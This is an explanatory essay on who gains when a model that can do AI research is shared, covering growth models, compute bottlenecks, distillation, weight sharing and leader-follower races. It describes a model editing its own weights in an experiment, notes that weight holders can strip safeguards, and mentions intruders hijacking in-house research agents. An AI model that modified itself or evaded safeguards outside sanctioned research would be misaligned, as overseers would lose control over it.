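# Who gains if a self-improving AI model is widely shared

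## What it means to share a model that can do AI research

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Suppose one developer has a model that already writes most of the code, runs the experiments and sorts the results, while a few hundred people decide what to try. A rival with fewer chips and an older model then obtains a copy. The rival might build a successor as good as the developer's own, build a worse one, or find that the copy helps very little. The outcome depends a good deal on what exactly the rival obtained and what it already had.

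The leader is the developer with the most capable model, and a follower is a developer that builds on what the leader has made. The frontier consists of the most capable models in existence at a given time, released or not, so a follower with access to the best model on sale may still be using a weaker one than the leader's own staff. A chart in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Claude's developer, Anthropic, marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from that model's release.

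### An old idea with several meanings

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design better machines still, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with extending Good's argument in 2001 and 2008 and popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which he may also have coined.

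According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, some observers see today's AI-assisted research as the early stages of Good's loop, while others see it as people using tools. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes many specialised tools, each of which automates some routine part of research, and researchers who join them into workflows. The process at today's companies does not much resemble a single machine that rewrites itself. Anyone who copied such a machine would have the whole process, but if the process also depends on tools, people, data and a great many chips, a copy of the model provides only one part of it.

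"Recursive self-improvement" has several meanings, as two of the nine economists behind the 2026 paper explain in a note for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Some people use the term for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the making of better models. Others keep it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and still others for an AI that improves itself with no human involved. Anthropic uses the last of these meanings, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been under way for some time, because researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The two statements are compatible because Thickstun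 is using the term more broadly. The broad sense is the useful one for questions about sharing, since a model that does half of a laboratory's research is already well worth copying.

Recursive self-improvement is a weaker claim than either full automation or self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation means that AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish it from automatability, because AI might be able to match human researchers at equal cost while regulation or slow adoption keeps the humans in their jobs. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as people or computing power.

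Good went straight from the first claim to something even stronger than the second, but that step does not hold in general. If AI did all the research at a laboratory, but each improvement was twice as hard to find as the last and made the AI researchers only slightly better, progress would still slow down. Progress can also accelerate without full automation. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, faster work on everything else would still compound. Acceleration sustains itself only if the feedback is strong enough, and based on the rough figures Cunningham and colleagues had in September 2026, it was not yet.

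### The inputs to a better model

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and rank them, design experiments (which includes writing code and collecting datasets), run the experiments, and analyse the results, which usually suggest new ideas. Automation is a matter of degree, since AI can help with one stage or carry out all of them.

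These stages require several inputs. One is researchers, human or artificial. Another is algorithms, the designs and training methods that determine how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had made it possible to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text with 1/700 of the training time, a reduction by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. A further input is data, which includes the text and other material a model learns from and the examples developers generate for later stages of training.

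Compute has three uses. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model. Experimental compute goes into the trials that show which ideas are worth putting into that run. Inference compute runs finished models, including AI researchers, so a laboratory that relies on them needs chips even before it runs any experiments.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, human researchers, AI capabilities, experimental compute and inference compute together produce better algorithms. Better algorithms, combined with training compute and data, produce more capable AI, which then helps improve the algorithms further. They describe how much each input matters by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when that input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. For example, if one percent more experimental compute brought 0.4 percent more algorithmic improvement, the elasticity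 would be 0.4. Elasticities can fall when inputs depend on each other. If a thousand AI researchers share enough chips for only ten experiments, they will spend most of their time waiting, even if they become more capable.

People disagree about how far better algorithms can replace more compute. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay of February 2026, gives the sceptics' rule of thumb that tenfold more compute takes a system from 90 percent reliability to 99, the next tenfold takes it only to 99.9, and the cost soon becomes astronomical. Optimists reply that plenty of easy algorithmic progress remains. The essay cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who puts efficiency gains at individual laboratories at about fourfold a year, with humans driving the research. Both sides could be right, in which case the outcome depends on whether affordable compute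 or easy algorithmic progress runs out first.

### From a published idea to the full recipe

The least a leader can share is an idea. Google researchers did this in 2017, when they published the Transformer, the neural-network design that all current frontier models use. Readers of such a paper don't have to discover the design themselves or test the alternatives that failed. They still have to write the code, gather the data, adapt the method to their own scale and pay for the training run. The idea raises their algorithmic efficiency but not their other inputs. If an AI model found the idea, publishing it doesn't give readers access to the model.

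Paid access is nearly the reverse, because the customer can use the model as a researcher but does not hold a copy of it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) announces access to the company's newest models through ChatGPT Work, its coding product Codex, and an API, which lets a customer's own programs send requests to a model on the seller's machines. A customer can have the model write training code, suggest experiments and look for the fault in a failed run, all for the customer's own system. Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT published a small example on 2 November, which The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous flagship, edited 0.016 percent of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of a much smaller model. The small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test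 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The starting score was low, but the case shows how an outside group can use a frontier model to work on another model that the group does hold.

The price of access covers the compute to run the model, so the customer needs chips only for experiments and training. The seller decides which requests the model refuses, can change the price or close the account, and may reserve its best model for its own staff.

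A customer who saves a model's answers can train another model on them. This is called distillation, and it gives the second model, the student, some of the abilities of the first, the teacher. The customer sends the teacher many prompts in the area of interest, records the answers and trains the student to reproduce them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists answers, reasoning and judgements about which answers are better as material for a student. The technique is common and often legitimate, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* objects to its systematic use without permission.

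How much of a model's ability can be copied depends partly on which of its outputs the copier can see. OpenAI shows users final answers, summaries of the model's reasoning and its use of tools, but withholds the exact reasoning. To test the effect of withholding it, the company ran an internal study in which all the student models started from the same pretrained model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that students trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than those trained on summaries, and that further training did not remove the difference. The study tested hacking skills and was run by a company that sells the teacher model, so it is only indirect evidence of how well copying transfers the ability to do AI research.

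Anyone distilling a model must already have a decent student model and the compute to train it, and the student learns little of any ability the prompts didn't cover. But the student belongs to whoever trained it, and no seller can switch it off.

Sharing a model's weights gives the recipient the model itself. With enough hardware, they can run as many copies as the hardware allows, train the model further on new data, and remove its safeguards. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not the training data or the full training recipe. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do much the same things as someone who downloads an open model's weights.

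The Rio Times article mainly describes an experiment in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a downloadable model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, graded answers to practice problems, and a workspace with the usual training tools disabled. The model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 percent on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. This took only a few hours on one graphics chip. But the newspaper found no independent replication of the preprint, the model withdrew its edits in five of eight reported sessions, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session also started from the original weights, so one gain never helped produce another. Still, the experiment required access to the weights, which customers who can only pay to use a model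 don't have.

Someone who receives a model's weights can improve that model with further training, but cannot repeat the original training run from the weights alone. Training a larger successor from scratch also requires data, methods and knowledge of which alternatives failed. The recipient might use the shared model to rediscover some of this, but only by running experiments that use compute, which is probably the scarcest resource for a developer that is behind.

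A fully open model fills most of this gap, because its developer publishes the training data and training code along with the weights. A recipient can repeat the run, change one step and see what difference it makes. The recipient still doesn't get the compute for such runs, the leader's next model, or all of the developer's practical skill. Chan and colleagues write that supervising large training runs involves rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and a code release probably can't contain all of that.

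### How much of the research AI does in late 2026

At the leading companies, AI systems now do much of the coding and experiment work under human direction. Anthropic attributes more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude, and CityNews reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's model research and development, meaning it completes most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. In September, OpenAI announced a "research intern" for well-defined tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an overview published by RAND in October, finds that AI automates significant parts of AI research but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. On 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with a rating of High for AI self-improvement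 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). It is the first model at that level that OpenAI has deployed outside the company, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The tests listed in the card include finding out why past OpenAI experiments failed, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip and cutting the time it takes to train a small language model. The model doesn't choose the goal in any of these tests, so the rating is compatible with RAND's findings.

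Sarma and colleagues say it is unclear how much faster AI progress has become as a result, because frontier developers do not systematically report what share of their research is automated, how much compute they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. The last of these would be especially useful for judging what a copied model is worth. A copy takes much of the leader's advantage with it if most improvements began as the model's ideas, but rather little if they began with people who had a great many chips. Sarma and colleagues also warn that research agents inside a laboratory have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. An intruder who took over such an agent might get parts of the recipe as well as the weights.

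### Measuring a lead

The most common scale for comparing leaders with followers is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. A single benchmark works poorly for comparisons over several years because weak models all fail a hard test and strong models all pass an easy one. The ECI accounts for the difficulty of each test, so models can be compared even if they took different ones. Its zero point is a convention, so the difference between two scores is meaningful but their ratio is not.

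Capability lag, the time between one group reaching a level of capability and another matching it, can be measured on such a scale. If the leader reaches a score in January and a follower reaches the same score in October, the lag is nine months.

Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI for their own estimates but warn that it has flaws, as does its main alternative, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol score almost the same on OpenAI's in-house version of the ECI, although several other tests show substantial differences between them. Only Astra reached the High level for self-improvement. So a follower could be close behind on the index but much further behind in the ability to do AI research.

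There are three main positions on who gains when such a model spreads. The first is that the leader pulls away, because it has each new model before anyone else and uses it to build the next. The second is that followers catch up, because copying a result takes far fewer resources than finding it. The third is that whoever owns the most compute gains most, because once everyone has the same AI researcher, the remaining difference is how many copies each can run and how many experiments those copies can carry out.

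## Growth models: the same AI researcher with unequal compute

A developer can get more research done by obtaining a better AI researcher or by buying more chips. The growth model of Cunningham and colleagues gives a way to compare them. Its main quantities are the AI's capability, C; algorithmic efficiency, A; and research effort, R, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single number.

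The model builds on a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones, in which researchers improve a technology and each improvement affects how hard the next one is to find. Ideas have become harder to find in agriculture and semiconductors, so steady progress there has taken more and more researchers. AI differs because the improved technology supplies some of the researchers, which creates a feedback loop.

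### When the loop sustains itself

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three elasticities exceeds 1:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $\dot A$ is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency improves. The fraction is the return to research, or the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by one percent, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The middle term is how strongly research effort responds to capability, and the last is how strongly capability responds to efficiency. If the product of the three is above 1, a gain in efficiency improves the AI, which then produces a larger gain in efficiency.

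Cunningham and colleagues have rough figures for two of the three terms. In the estimates they use, algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. They define C as the exponential of the ECI, so each ECI point represents the same proportional gain in capability. A regression of ECI scores on training compute gives about 6.5 for the last term, assuming that a better algorithm is worth exactly as much as the compute it saves. One percent more efficiency then adds 0.065 ECI points. For the loop to close, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by one percent, which means a whole point has to raise it by about 15 percent.

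Nobody has measured how much each point adds to productivity, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. In a later survey, Anthropic engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, a one percent gain in efficiency leads to another 0.6 percent, then 0.3 percent, and the gains shrink toward zero.

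The 9 percent could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their productivity gains, and making people four times as productive raises total research effort by less than fourfold, because research also needs compute. The survey also comes from the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one that supplies the 16 points. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest point may have brought a larger gain than the first.

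The threshold is also uncertain. The threefold figure for algorithmic progress covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. One estimate for the whole development process is tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. But inputs may have grown faster too, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration is best taken as evidence that the loop is within about a factor of two of sustaining itself, in either direction.

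Other estimates are about as uncertain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite returns to research of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI, which would produce acceleration after full automation if nothing else prevented it. They judge that present gains are still below the threshold but probably approaching it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, ran a different model many times, varying the uncertain inputs, and progress eventually accelerated by itself in 49 percent of the runs.

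The threshold matters for sharing because, below it, a constant advantage in people or chips produces a lead that levels off, while above it the lead keeps growing until some part of the loop weakens.

### Two developers, one model

In a hypothetical example, two developers employ equal numbers of people, but the leader has ten times as much compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, and its model is 5 ECI points better. The leader then gives the follower that model's weights.

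The follower now has the leader's C, but not its A, its data or its chips.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring AI labour as $K C^{\gamma}$, where K is inference compute, C is the exponential of the model's ECI, and γ is the value of better AI researchers relative to more of them. If γ were 1, doubling C would be worth as much as doubling the number of copies. Existing estimates imply that γ is only 0.15 to 0.3, though they are based on a 2023 study of older models and combine results from different tasks. On these estimates, closing a 5-point ECI gap multiplies the follower's AI labour by $e^{5\gamma}$, or 2.1 to 4.5.

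AI labour is only one input to research. To weigh the inputs, Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result that if a firm divides its budget optimally, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. No developer publishes these shares, so suppose they are 0.3 for people, 0.5 for experimental compute and 0.2 for inference compute.

| Change | AI labour | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 5 more ECI points, γ = 0.15 | × 2.1 | × 1.16 |
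| 5 more ECI points, γ = 0.3 | × 4.5 | × 1.35 |
| 10 times the compute, same model | × 10 | × 5.0 |

The leader's research effort is 5.8 to 6.8 times the follower's before the handover and 5 times afterwards. The follower gains about as much as it would from 24 to 54 percent more compute, but most of the gap remains.

This doesn't depend much on the value of γ. At 9 percent a point, the figure from the survey of engineers, 5 points would raise the follower's research effort by half. At 15 percent, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, 5 points would double it. It also doesn't help the follower much if AI takes over more of the work. With shares of 0.1 for people, 0.4 for experiments and 0.5 for inference, the shared model has a larger effect, multiplying the follower's research effort by 1.5 to 2.1, but having ten times the compute multiplies research effort by 7.9, because experiments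 and inference both run on chips.

Training compute widens the gap further. At a response of 6.5, a tenfold advantage in training compute is worth about 15 ECI points when two developers have the same algorithms and data, which is three times the gap that the handover closed. A follower whose algorithms need three times as much compute loses another 7 points. It would probably do better to keep training the model it received than to start from scratch.

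The calculation leaves out the work the follower avoids by copying the leader's results. It also applies elasticities, which describe small changes, to a tenfold difference. A more basic weakness is that the formula allows enough copies of a weak model to replace a strong one, which Tadepalli finds implausible for research. By the same logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

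Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The tasks depend on each other, so the ones AI can't do slow the rest. On this view, a shared model could be worth much more to the recipient, since it might do tasks that no number of copies of an older model could do, but the recipient would still need chips to run it.

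Tadepalli's formula shows how much this matters when the two developers have unequal compute. Suppose each has 100 human researchers, and the shared model can do the work of another 100 researchers on the follower's chips and 1,000 on the leader's. These figures are again invented. The table gives each developer's research capacity, measured in researchers, using Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for how easily one task can replace another.

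| Share of tasks the model can do | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 152 | 171 |
| 50% | 200 | 428 |
| 90% | 200 | 1,099 |

When the model can do a fifth of the tasks, having ten times the compute hardly helps, because both developers are waiting for their human staff to do the rest. When it can do half, the follower's chips are all busy and its staff are fully occupied with the other half. Beyond that, a more capable model only spreads the follower's chips over more tasks, while the leader keeps gaining until the model can do about 91 percent of the work. Extra compute therefore matters much more once AI researchers can do nearly everything. Tadepalli counts only inference compute, so the calculation leaves out any shortage of experiments or training runs.

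### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A follower with excellent AI researchers and few chips would like to think harder and run fewer experiments. Whether this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and choosing experiments carefully can make up for running fewer of them. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and extra thought is of little use without experiments to test it. Constant spending shares, as in the first worked example, correspond to a σ of exactly 1.

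Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If firms react by buying far more compute per employee, they are treating the two as good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, based on 27 observations that each covered one firm in one year.

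They then tried a version that measures compute by how many near-frontier experiments it can run. It assumes that a firm needs experiments near the size of its largest models, which had been growing so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that more labour adds nothing without more frontier-scale experiments.

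The 2.58 estimate favours small developers, but only within limits, because their AI researchers still need chips to run. The −0.10 estimate strongly favours large developers. If the −0.10 estimate is right, a follower with enough compute for only one frontier-scale experiment gains almost nothing from having a better researcher plan it. The follower could still improve its own smaller models by running many experiments near their size, but it would have trouble advancing the frontier.

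Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every firm in every year, whereas later estimates suggest that most compute goes to experiments. Still, there is some reason to trust the second version more. Its result stayed on the side of complements in every check, while the first version's estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, also on the side of complements, when compute prices were calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu also point out that adding the scale of training to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

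A follower might escape the problem by learning more from small experiments. If it can predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-scale trial. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small scales already works in some cases, and that further research could plausibly improve it. An AI researcher good at such extrapolation would be unusually valuable to a developer with few chips.

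### Algorithms that need large training runs

Even if the follower's AI researchers find a better algorithm, it may be worth less to the follower than to the leader, because the savings from an algorithm can grow with the amount of compute used. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, the older network design that Transformers replaced in language models. To predict text as well as the Transformer, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one, which takes more training. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the switch to Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

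Most of the other improvements they tested each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and by about the same factor at every size. The exception, whose effect they calculated mathematically, was the 2022 discovery that developers had been making models too large for their training data. That discovery and the move to Transformers together account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains they reconstruct for 2012 to 2023. In total, efficiency rose more than 3,000-fold for frontier developers, but may have risen only about 20-fold for someone who stayed with tiny training runs.

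Gundlach and colleagues conclude that larger developers gain more from better algorithms. Small developers may also fail to recognise a better algorithm, because an idea that greatly improves large training runs can look unremarkable in a small test. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If the leader has 10 units of training compute and the follower has 1, raising algorithmic efficiency from 1 to 10 for both raises the leader's capability from 10 to 100 but leaves the follower's at 1. In this case, the follower would gain very little even if the leader published its whole recipe.

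The record so far favours large developers, but the evidence is limited. The study's networks had at most 29 million weights, so its figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation, and it doesn't cover the methods that have since taught models to reason at length. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they were looking for them. Compute was growing quickly, and there was little reward for finding other kinds. A follower could set its AI researchers to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

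### How many copies can work at once

More chips allow more copies of an AI researcher, and the calculations above assumed that extra copies always help. Trammell (2026) doubts this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, usually over several rounds. Some steps in AI research must also wait for earlier ones. Researchers also have to divide the work, learn from each other and avoid duplicating it.

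Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a developer can use at once. Better tools raise the ceiling. If they raise it as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual models hold. If the ceiling rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, acceleration still occurs but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

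A low ceiling favours the smaller developer. If only 1,000 copies can work usefully together, a leader with enough chips to run 10,000 has no advantage in AI labour over a follower with enough to run 1,000, though it could still gain an advantage by using the spare chips for experiments or training. But the ceiling may differ between the two developers, because some tools raise it. Trammell's examples include Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents. Such software is separate from a model's weights, so a leader could share the weights and keep the software.

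Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how quickly the ceiling rises. In one relevant experiment, METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small public language model. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each one percent of improvement. The agents found their first gains much more cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on a narrow problem, but if research in general were like this, even a small laboratory could afford nearly all the AI labour worth buying, and human ideas would be the scarce input for everyone.

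Copies of one model also tend to think alike. Trammell considers this a severe limitation at present, and says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A follower that runs the leader's model may therefore repeat much of the leader's work, catching up in places but adding little that is new.

### Revenue and improvements that flow back

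So far, each developer's stock of chips has been fixed. In a fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues let better AI earn more money, which then buys compute and data for the next round. The money can be the output of a whole economy or the revenue of one firm. This loop adds to the algorithmic one, so the two together can sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that individual firms already benefit from this loop, although it is slower than the algorithmic one because chips take longer to obtain than software. They also note that today's AI budgets depend much more on investors' expectations than on revenue.

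Selling access brings the leader revenue. The follower pays for a better AI researcher, and its payments help the leader buy chips, which are worth more on the figures above. If the leader releases the model openly instead, other companies can run the same weights and sell access themselves, which should push the price down towards the cost of the computing. The leader then has less to spend on its next model, though the follower can't charge much for the shared model either. This probably narrows the gap, but it's hard to tell by how much, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimating their condition with economic loops as future work.

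The leader may also get something back from what it shares. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several developers who benefit from each other's improvements. Each developer has a reproduction number, which compares how much an improvement in AI helps produce further improvements with how quickly those become harder to find. If the number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. In the basic version of the model, more compute speeds up progress but doesn't change this number.

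Sharing improvements can let developers sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. If two developers each have a self-improvement loop with a strength of 0.6, too weak to sustain an acceleration, and each passes improvements to the other with a strength of 0.5, the combined strength is 1.1 and gains grow as they circulate. In one of Burtsev's simulations, an open network of three developers took 2.8 years to get from roughly human-level AI to AI well beyond it, while three closed laboratories took 6.1 years, even though the open network put in 20 percent less research effort. Burtsev chose the parameters for illustration, so the direction of the result matters more than the number of years.

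The result depends on both developers sharing their improvements. If the follower in the two-developer example keeps its improvements private, the combined figure stays at 0.6, however much the leader shares.

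## Models of a race: does sharing help the follower catch up?

The worked examples so far compared two developers at a single moment. In a race, the leader keeps advancing after it shares a model, so the follower has to do more than match that model to catch up.

### The argument for a lasting lead

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that access to chips could give one side a lead in AI, and that AI which helps build better AI might make that lead last. He was writing about countries rather than companies, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with results similar to those of OpenAI's o1. If China couldn't get millions of chips, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least for a while, and it was possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If China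 did get the chips, he expected both sides to have such systems.

Amodei didn't think R1 counted against this. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, so it had substantial compute. The training method behind R1 was also new enough that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and any company with a strong base model could afford that. Amodei expected the opportunity to disappear as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions. If he is right, followers have their best chance just after someone finds a new method and before anyone has scaled it up. AI models that often found new methods would give followers more of these chances.

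His company later made the claim more firmly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to more improvements, and the process speeds up as models do more of the research. The paper suggests that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

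But Anthropic says the lead of 12 to 24 months requires the United States to deal with gaps in the chip controls and with large-scale distillation of American models. It thinks Chinese laboratories are close behind partly because of their talent and partly because of those gaps and distillation. So the company doesn't expect self-improvement to protect a leader whose models others can freely copy. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells some of these models and competes with the companies that the restrictions would hold back.

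ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter reply to the paper, disputes how much such a lead would be worth. Electricity took decades to change armies, and more than ten other general-purpose technologies also spread slowly. The reply acknowledges that AI could be different, especially if recursive self-improvement speeds things up.

### The follower who skips the early steps

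Parker Whitfill, co-author of the study of compute bottlenecks, doubts that self-improvement protects the leader at all. In his example, OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The follower is now ahead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

The saving could be large. Suppose two companies start with $8 billion each, and each model generation costs $2 billion to develop. The company that develops GPT-6, GPT-7 and GPT-8 has $2 billion left for GPT-9, while the follower still has $8 billion.

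This argument holds better for money than for time. OpenAI would have GPT-8 before anyone else could use it, and would probably have started on GPT-9 by the time the follower got access. OpenAI would also still own the chips it bought with some of the $6 billion, and would have earned revenue from its earlier models. The follower gets ahead only if its savings outweigh these advantages. Still, if followers could do this every time, investors would have much less reason to pay for GPT-8.

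OpenAI could forbid customers to use GPT-8 to build competing models, but Whitfill asks how it would enforce such a ban, legally or technically. A customer who asks for help with a training script could be building either a rival to GPT-8 or a spam filter.

The leader can also protect itself without knowing what its customers are doing. It could keep GPT-8 for its own staff and sell a much weaker general model, a model that is very good at one narrow job, or products that GPT-8 has made. It could also sell access to GPT-8 but limit how much each customer can run. Most customers would hardly notice the limit, but a follower trying to run thousands of AI researchers around the clock would reach it quickly. Companies already use versions of some of these measures. All of the measures reduce the leader's revenue somewhat, and none of them help if someone steals the weights.

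### Cheaper training helps both sides

Even a follower that gets nothing from the leader can wait for training to become cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93 percent accuracy in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. Chips had become cheaper, and better algorithms needed less computing. Their model combines the two:

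$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $i$ is the investment in dollars, $f_h$ converts dollars into computing operations, and $f_a$ converts those operations into performance, $p$. Both functions improve over time.

As a result, any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). Any given budget, including the leader's, also buys more performance (the performance effect).

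Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to reach this year and the cost falls fourfold each year. A follower with $62.5 million can reach it in two years, and someone with $1 million in about five. But after two years, the leader's $1 billion buys a model that would cost $16 billion today. The follower has reached the leader's old position, and the leader can still spend 16 times as much. Amodei expects the same in practice, because companies put nearly all their efficiency gains into smarter models instead of cheaper ones.

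The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely improves the leader's accuracy, and everyone else catches up. Parts of AI research may also have a ceiling. Once a model writes training code without mistakes, a better model can't write it much better, so a follower with last year's model loses little on that task. Choosing what to work on probably has a much higher ceiling, or none at all.

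New abilities can also appear quite suddenly as performance rises, and only the leader has them until costs fall. If running a whole research project unaided is one of them, having it alone for a while would matter more than a similar lead in, say, translation, because the leader could use it to get further ahead.

Pilz and colleagues start with three simplifying assumptions: budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better efficiency, and developers use only models they have trained themselves. They then relax all three. The first two made followers' prospects look better than they are, because large developers have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods to themselves. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Such methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs,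 someone leaks them, or another laboratory finds them independently.

Relaxing the third assumption helps followers, because anyone who downloads a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. Sharing weights gives followers the access effect immediately, but it doesn't improve the models they can train on their own budgets unless the shared model can find better algorithms. Pilz and colleagues raise that possibility in a footnote, but expect it to favour large developers, who could run more automated researchers than anyone else.

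### A race in ECI points

The faster the leader improves, the larger the capability gap that a given time lag produces. A follower four months behind trails by 5 ECI points if the leader gains 15 points a year, and by 10 points if it gains 30.

This example uses invented speeds. Two developers have each been gaining 15 points a year, and the follower is four months, or 5 points, behind. The leader then builds a model good enough at research to raise the leader's pace to 30 points a year. The follower has fewer chips and continues at 15 points a year, whatever the leader shares with it.

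| What the leader shares | How far behind the follower is |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 points after a year |
| Its current model, once, at the start | 0 points at first, 15 after a year |
| Its current model, every four months | Never more than 5 points |
| A four-month-old model, every four months | 10 to 15 points, once the pattern settles |

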